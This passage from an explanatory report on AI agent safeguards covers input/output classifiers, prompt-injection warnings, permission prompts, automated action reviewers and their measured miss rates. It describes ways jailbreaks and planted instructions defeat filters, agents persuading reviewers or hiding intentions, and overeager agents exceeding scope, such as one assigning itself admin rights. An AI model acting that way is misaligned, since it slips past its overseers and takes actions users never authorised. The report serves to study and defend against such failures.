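The researchers more than offset that extra computation by adding a first stage that needs very little. A *linear probe* is a simple formula applied to the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes anyway while writing. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can check every exchange as the answer appears. When its score passes a low threshold, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Out of a million exchanges, about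 55,000 go to the second stage and about 500 end in a refusal. Many false alarms in the first stage are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. Combining the scores also catches more attacks than either classifier does alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

A second stage can also dismiss a correct alarm. The invoice example used error rates from a coding gate. Anthropic found that the gate's second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. It dismissed about 95% of the false alarms, but also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

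Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design so that they could compare it with the new one:

| | 2025 system as first published | Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Under 5% of automated attacks succeeded | 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts | 1 serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 points more than without filters | 0.073% of traffic | 0.05% of traffic |
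| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 100 (reference) | 3.5 |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack on the 2026 system got answers to all eight.

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The refusal rate is seven or eight times lower than the figure published in 2025, but only about a third lower than the rebuilt version's. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic in which the classifier's decisions were recorded but not enforced. Since real misuse is rare, many of those flags were probably false alarms.

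### Filters on models anyone can use

Anthropic developed these systems mainly to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2026, filters against cyberattacks became just as prominent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its generally released models have classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as malware development. The models involved in the summer's evaluation incidents ran without these classifiers because the tests were meant to measure the models' capabilities.

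Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, depended on such filters more than any earlier Claude model. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers it and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

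Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the arrangement still applies to Fable 5.2, the current version. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology and chemistry go to the newer Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning rather than sending them to another model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. At the invoice company, a supplier's notice about a malware attack might do so. Companies that reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops instead of going to another model.

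OpenAI uses a similar combination. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that a fast classifier scans every GPT-5.6 conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In two of the three GPT-5.6 models, another classifier monitors the activations and can pause an answer while a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

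### Warning the agent about what it reads

Filters on requests guard against users who may be hostile, but in prompt injection the user is innocent and the attack is in an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. In Claude Code, a probe scans all such material before it enters the agent's context. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, then according to Anthropic the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request, rather than removing the content.

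A warning works better than a block here because legitimate documents often contain instructions. Invoices specify whom to pay and by when, and suppliers do change banks. A filter that deleted every message with new bank details would also delete the genuine ones, and no classifier can identify those from the wording alone. The warning makes the agent more careful, and the list of approved payees blocks the payment if the agent is still deceived.

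The probe is paired with an automated gate on the agent's actions. The gate does not receive the retrieved text, so the text cannot directly influence its decisions. To succeed, a planted instruction has to go undetected by the probe, get the agent to follow it, and result in an action that the gate classifies as consistent with the user's request.

Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to measure how well such defences work. The firm ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios.

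| Product and model | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode (probe and automated gate) | 0% |
| Claude Code with the latest Claude models, on average | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review (automated gate) | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The Claude Code results are of little use for judging the probe, because the models resisted almost everything without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the extra safeguards had very little room to improve on it. The Codex results are more informative about automated checks, since Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%.

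Even zero successes in 720 attempts leaves some uncertainty. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But they were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so as many as 4% of new scenarios could still contain an attack that works.

The firm had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so none of the products faced attacks designed for it. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. The firm did not test the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results. It also did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September and which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

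### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a classifier's score must be before the filter intervenes. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits, such as a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the refusal rate on one set of ordinary conversations.

The costs of the two kinds of error offer another way to choose. If wrongly blocking a request costs $C_b$ and letting a harmful one through costs $C_m$, blocking is cheaper on average whenever the probability *q* that the request is harmful satisfies

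$$q > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

Suppose a wrongful block costs the invoice company €5 of an employee's time and a missed fraud costs €50,000. The filter should then block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of fraud, even though nearly everything it blocks will be legitimate. This works only if the classifier's estimates are accurate for probabilities that low, and few people have enough examples of fraud to check.

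Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a policy with the same logic. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter often reaches only the probably harmless material in the margin.

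Shortly after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work within the margin and that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

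A better classifier can reduce false alarms without giving up much protection. Fable 5 was launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote its policy to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%, which mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

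### Block, warn or hand over to a weaker model

Blocking is the simplest response to a flag, but it can leave an agent's task half finished. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company's interface may report a block partway through a response. If this happens after the invoice assistant makes a payment but before recording it, a harness that restarts the task could pay twice. The harness needs to treat a block as a separate outcome and check what the agent has already done.

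A false alarm does much less harm if the request goes to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer. This only makes sense if the weaker model cannot provide the dangerous help itself. The user also needs to know about the switch. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical report, but users were not notified when it happened. After what the software developer Simon Willison described as a huge outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Hidden weakening is especially troublesome in an agent, because its operator cannot tell a filtered result from an ordinary mistake.

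A filter can also send uncertain cases to someone else for review. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker for tool calls with four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. If the language model that judges ambiguous cases is unavailable, the verdict is review, so an outage does not let an action through unexamined.

OpenAI may temporarily cut off an account after repeated suspicious activity. If a company does not send a separate identifier for each of its users, one user's activity can cause the whole company to lose access. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests.

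### Attackers and defenders ask the same questions

The wording of a request may not settle whether to answer it, because a security tester and a criminal may use the same words to ask whether a server has a flaw. Anthropic therefore divides cyber requests into four classes. Its filters for Fable 5 aim to block prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk dual uses, including authorised break-in tests and exploit development, until the company can better verify who is asking. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, often get through, although the safety margin catches many of them. The filters are not supposed to block benign work such as debugging and installing security updates.

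A legitimate break-in test differs from a crime in having the system owner's permission, which is usually given outside the conversation. A criminal could falsely claim to have it. The same problem arises in biology, where makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

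Cybersecurity defenders bear much of the burden when filters block legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates from leading models. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms from routine defensive work, including "CVE", the standard abbreviation for catalogued software flaws, often caused requests to be sent to the weaker model. Developers try to reduce this problem by giving vetted users access with fewer filters, as in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

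The invoice company also receives dual-use requests. An honest clerk and a thief would both write, "Change this supplier's bank details." A filter cannot tell from the wording which of them sent the request, but a phone call to the supplier would show whether the change is legitimate.

### Projects in pieces

Someone can also split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. A filter that examines one exchange at a time may miss the project even if it classifies every exchange correctly. To detect such patterns, Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations.

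AgentTrust applies the same idea within a session. It records earlier actions and raises an alarm when they match one of seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of secrets and later sending data to an outside address. Yang reports correct verdicts in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but had patched the rules beforehand and does not present this as a test on unseen cases. Such a tracker can only recognise sequences that someone has described, and it has no record of steps taken in another session or with another company's model.

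Fixed test sets also make filters look stronger than they are, because attackers who adapt to a particular filter do better. Experts showed this when they found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system.

### What a beatable filter is worth

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. In tests, four attacks got the older design to answer all the forbidden questions, and testers needed 27 hours on average to find one. Testers found one serious weakness in the 2026 system after 30 hours, and it did not get the system to answer all the questions.

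Partial protection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of getting detailed help with every step of a long project. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial help. With ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply if one technique works on every step, which is why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

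Failed attempts also make the attacker more visible, because each flagged request leaves a record that can lead to a review or the loss of an account. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters. Without filters, an attacker could ask the same questions in an afternoon and look like any other customer.

This deterrent weakens when a technique becomes public, because people who copy it do not have to repeat the search. It also protects only capabilities that attackers cannot easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for both, along with how many tasks the technique works on and how much effort it takes to turn into an attack. One example is a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then but would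 rate at zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

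## Approving individual actions: people and automated reviewers

When the wording of a request doesn't reveal whether the requester is honest, a reviewer has to judge the action itself. In an approval step, the harness holds a proposed tool call until a person or another program accepts or refuses it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such a step in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. Their survey, which covers products and research up to April 2026, also sorts the designs by what is paused, what the approver sees and how the approver can respond.

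### Which actions wait

The invoice company cannot have a person approve every action. At ten seconds each, approving one day's 100,000 actions would take about 278 hours. The company therefore needs a rule for when the system should pause for approval.

Some products ask for approval before every command. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would cross the boundary. Wang and colleagues report that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Products also match commands against lists of dangerous patterns or follow user-written rules. Microsoft's Agent Framework can pause when the agent reports low confidence, but this would not stop an overeager agent that is confident and wrong. For the invoice assistant, the best triggers are facts that ordinary software can check: the supplier's account number changed in the past month, the amount is far above the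 supplier's usual bill, or an email is going to a new address.

The company also chooses how much one approval covers. Most products ask for approval of each command. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished change. Plans are quicker to review, but someone approving "pay this week's invoices" wouldn't see that an attacker had altered the bank details on one invoice. A list of the week's 30 payments, with changed accounts marked, would show the alteration and take only a few minutes to read.

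Some products let the approver edit the action or attach a comment, as well as approve or reject it. Many also offer "always allow", which saves time but permanently expands what the agent can do without approval. Wang and colleagues found that few products let users narrow these permissions later, and that users rarely do so.

### What the approver sees

An approval prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" doesn't tell the user what the action is. By default, Claude Code shows the command itself, which helps people who can read it. The survey found more informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mostly on file edits and plans. Most prompts are for single commands, which usually come with the least explanation.

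A reviewer can see a complete command and still not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested and that Claude Code's automated reviewer allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The paper's system, CAPER, uses a sandbox to find out what a command does and gives an automated approver a short report of the effects. With that report, the approver blocked both commands. The agent then did both jobs safely. For the database update, it made a backup and ran only the part it needed. The typical report was under 1 kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, and approval took about as long as it did without the report.

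A company cannot test a bank transfer in a sandbox, but it can look up equivalent facts. The clerk's screen could show the name registered to the account, the date the account number last changed and the amount of the supplier's previous bill.

### One approval for one exact action

Suppose the clerk approves a payment of €4,200. If the harness records only "payment approved" and prompts the model to continue, the model writes a new tool call, which might contain a different account number, especially if the model has read another email in the meantime. The harness should store the approved call with all its arguments, execute that copy once, and treat any change as a new request.

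OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes how to pause a run for human approval. The harness records the pending call instead of executing it, and saves the state of the run. Once someone has decided whether to approve the call, the same run continues from the saved state, even if the decision took days. For sensitive work, the guide recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

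An approved call can have a different effect by the time it runs, even if the call itself has not changed. "Pay supplier 118" sends the money to whatever account the database lists at that moment, and "run the deployment script" runs whatever the script then contains. The approved call should therefore include the account number or a hash of the script's contents.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. OpenAI's guide recommends that the system *fail closed*, meaning that the action does not run. For an invoice, the result is at worst a late fee. The system should tell the agent that the request expired and was not refused, because otherwise the agent may drop a legitimate payment.

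### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post by its engineers put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve most actions if few were out of bounds. At the invoice company, where one action in 10,000 is out of bounds, a perfect reviewer shown every action would approve 99.99% of them.

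Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, but someone may also reject a safe plan because they want to build the feature differently.

The settings people choose are clearer evidence of impatience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second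 copy of the coding agent with its checks disabled.

Requesting approval too often can thus lead to less oversight than requesting it rarely. In a post about its automated code reviewer, OpenAI drew the same conclusion and accepted finding somewhat fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, use a coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

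The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, *auto mode*, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

Older research explains part of this. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a simulated flight task in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a usually reliable automated aid were more likely than people without one to miss problems the aid failed to point out. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target, as baggage screeners do, miss it far more often when it seldom appears. A tester who has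 approved dozens of harmless commands from a competent agent is checking a usually reliable system for a problem that seldom appears.

Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not the low starting point. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Some may have been unable to read it, and others may not have cared because the code was not theirs. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore not be enough to make them good reviewers.

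The study has several limits. Developers might be more careful with their own production database than with a stranger's test project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, although they didn't know what was being evaluated. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. It published only catch rates for the experiment. A full comparison would include how many harmless commands each side blocked, because a reviewer that blocks everything catches 100% of dangerous ones.

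The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to judge than commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings files cannot turn it on, so a repository downloaded from a stranger cannot change how its own commands are approved. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

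Many actions run without review. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions allowed by narrow rules that the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also skip review because the user can inspect them later through version control. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands run unreviewed. The reviewer, a language model separate from the agent, judges all other actions: running shell commands, making web requests, calling external services, changing files outside the project and starting helper agents.

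For each of these actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote because, as Anthropic's engineers explain, the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. The harness also removes tool results, which could contain planted instructions.

The engineers also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. With only tool calls, the reviewer had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123", a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

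The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover irreversible deletion, weakened security, untrusted code, data sent to services the user never named, and changes to shared systems. An organisation can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts. Under these instructions, the reviewer should judge an action by what it does, so a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script counts as destructive. It should also treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

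In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because it didn't match the request. Auto mode would have a good chance of stopping the unauthorised subscription renewal at the invoice company for the same reason. The user asked the assistant to process invoices, but the tool call signs a contract, and the reviewer never receives the agent's argument that processing the invoices requires signing it.

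Some actions stay blocked in auto mode even if the user asks for them. To send secrets to an outside address, for example, the user has to leave that mode or run the command by hand.

Helper agents need extra checks because a helper receives its task from the main agent in the place where a user's request would normally be, which makes everything it does look authorised. Auto mode reviews the task before the main agent hands it over. When the helper finishes, auto mode reviews its whole history of actions and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

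### A quick check, then a slower one

The review has two stages. The first is a quick check in which the model answers with a single word to allow or block the action, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

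Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 52 real cases | 1,000 synthetic cases |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most important figure in the table and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked.

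In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer interpreted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as covering a later, similar action. Changing the reviewer's instructions did not fix this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

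Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the engineers gave it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic had not seen part of the test material, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the known attacks.

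When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, the process ends.

These limits suit a coding session better than an assistant that runs all day. In the earlier example, the gate produced about 408 blocks a day, nearly all of them false alarms. If the company treated the whole day as one session, the assistant would reach 20 blocks in a little over an hour. The company could avoid this by counting blocks separately for each invoice. Several blocks on one invoice would also be a much better sign of trouble.

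### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

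The two products make different choices about what the reviewer should know, as OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, makes clear:

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Everything except reading, narrowly allowed actions and edits to project files | Requests to leave the sandbox, some calls to outside tools, visits to new websites |
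| The agent's messages | Withheld | Included, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Results of tool calls | Withheld | Relevant results included |
| Further checks by the reviewer | Whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination; the state of the repository before a command that could discard work not yet stored in version control | Occasional read-only checks |
| Repeated refusals | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews |
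| Overeager actions missed in the developer's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row does not show that Auto-review is more accurate, because the two companies used different material and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise. A reviewer that reads tool results can find out who owns the job the agent is trying to cancel, but it is also exposed to planted text and to persuasion by the agent.

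Users can override a refusal in Codex. The override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. If users cannot authorise such an action under the organisation's policy, the reviewer can refuse again.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This measures convenience, not safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, and the tester experiment suggests that a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was safe.

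Trębacz and colleagues caution that red-teamers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They also say the reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

### 128 ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in its first independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left its limits vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user was entitled to.

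Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%. Part of the gap comes from actions that auto mode does not review. When the agent lacked the expected command, it often got the same result by editing a file in the project, and such edits made up 37% of the actions. Ji and colleagues counted every out-of-scope edit as a miss. Among the actions that reached the reviewer, the miss rate was still 70%, and the reviewer blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

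The rest of the gap comes mainly from the test material. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had recognised as wrong in a real session. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and deliberately left the difference between them unclear. They say their result reflects a fundamentally different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Neither figure gives the miss rate for another company's agent. Auto mode was also more likely to miss an action that affected a single wrong object than one that affected many, presumably because bulk deletion looks dangerous whoever owns the files.

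In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. The agents took 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of them broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. A careful human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess or ask.

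The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, and submitted the same recorded actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened by moving a threshold alone. The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions and vary between runs, with 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 missed.

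A stronger reviewing model did not have the same effect. Codex missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual reviewer and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, but only because that model refused to perform the slower check and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

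These results support Wang and colleagues' argument for keeping people involved, although auto mode and Auto-review have outdated their April statement that no deployed product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They argued that a request often leaves out what the user wants, and that no model, however capable, can recover information nobody gave it. But the user can supply that information before the moment of approval. Stating the limits at the start worked even better, because it also guided the agents. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

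Reviewers still made some errors after the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. In a common test procedure with several models, reviewers that knew the rules missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. Auto mode withholds tool results from its reviewer, which makes such misses more likely. A company could prevent some of them by having trusted software look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the reviewer.

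Codex's reviewer made a different kind of error. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A rule that blocks every action rated as poorly authorised would prevent such approvals.

The test included no attackers who adapt to the reviewer, and the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Real instructions will have more gaps, but the invoice company can supply much of the missing detail with little effort. It can replace "Pay the outstanding invoices" with "Pay invoices that match an approved order, to the account on file, and nothing else," so that the assistant and its reviewer have a rule to apply and don't have to guess.

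### When a careful person is worth the cost

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its engineers call auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step back for those who examine every action carefully.

A simple comparison shows where careful review pays. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *r* the share of bad actions the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a bad action and *c* the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile when

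$$p\,r\,L > c$$

Suppose one routine payment in 10,000 is wrong and the average loss is €4,200. A clerk paid €30 an hour who glances at each payment for ten seconds costs about 8 cents per payment. If the clerk catches 13.6% of the errors, as the testers did, each glance saves about 6 cents on average, so the company loses money on the checks.

By contrast, if one in 200 changes to bank details is fraudulent, a successful fraud costs €10,000, and a €5 phone call to the supplier exposes 90% of frauds, each call prevents an average loss of €45. An automated gate that has already removed some of the bad cases lowers *p*, which reduces the value of either review.

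The phone call works well because it brings in information that the assistant lacks and an attacker's email cannot change. The clerk must use the number already on file, since the one on the invoice may belong to the attacker. A person who only rereads what the automated reviewer has read adds no such information. Human review is most useful where the person knows or can find out something new, where the loss would be large or irreversible, and where there are few enough cases to give each one some time.

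The company can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by using Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a fake request with an obvious fault and counting how often clerks refuse it. If clerks stop only one in seven, the approval step offers little protection.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). A 2026 amendment delayed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the obligations apply from August 2028. Annex III includes the screening of job applicants, but an assistant that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside it.

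Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

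The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A company could give its staff a stop button, a briefing on automation bias and hundreds of prompts a day, and cite each as an oversight measure. There would be serious doubt about whether the staff could then oversee the system "effectively", and a record of how many planted errors they caught would be among the best evidence either way.

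## Monitoring sessions as they run and after they end

Some bad actions pass every check described so far, and others are never checked, so the invoice company also needs a *monitor*, a system that reads what the agent does over a session and raises alerts. While a gate must decide on one proposed action within seconds, a monitor can examine the whole task, including actions that ran without review. It is useful even after harm is done, because the company can learn what to undo and prevent a repeat.

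The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

### What a monitor reads

| Evidence | What it can reveal at the invoice company | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A payment to a new account, or 300 database lookups in a task that needs one | The reason for the action |
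| Tool results and other text the agent read | An invoice with planted instructions, or a refusal just before the agent changed course | Anything the agent did outside its tools |
| Chain of thought | A plan to renew a subscription nobody mentioned | Reasoning the model does not write down |
| Network and system records | A connection that no tool call explains | The task behind the connection |
| Activations | An internal pattern that often accompanies cheating | An explanation that a clerk could check |

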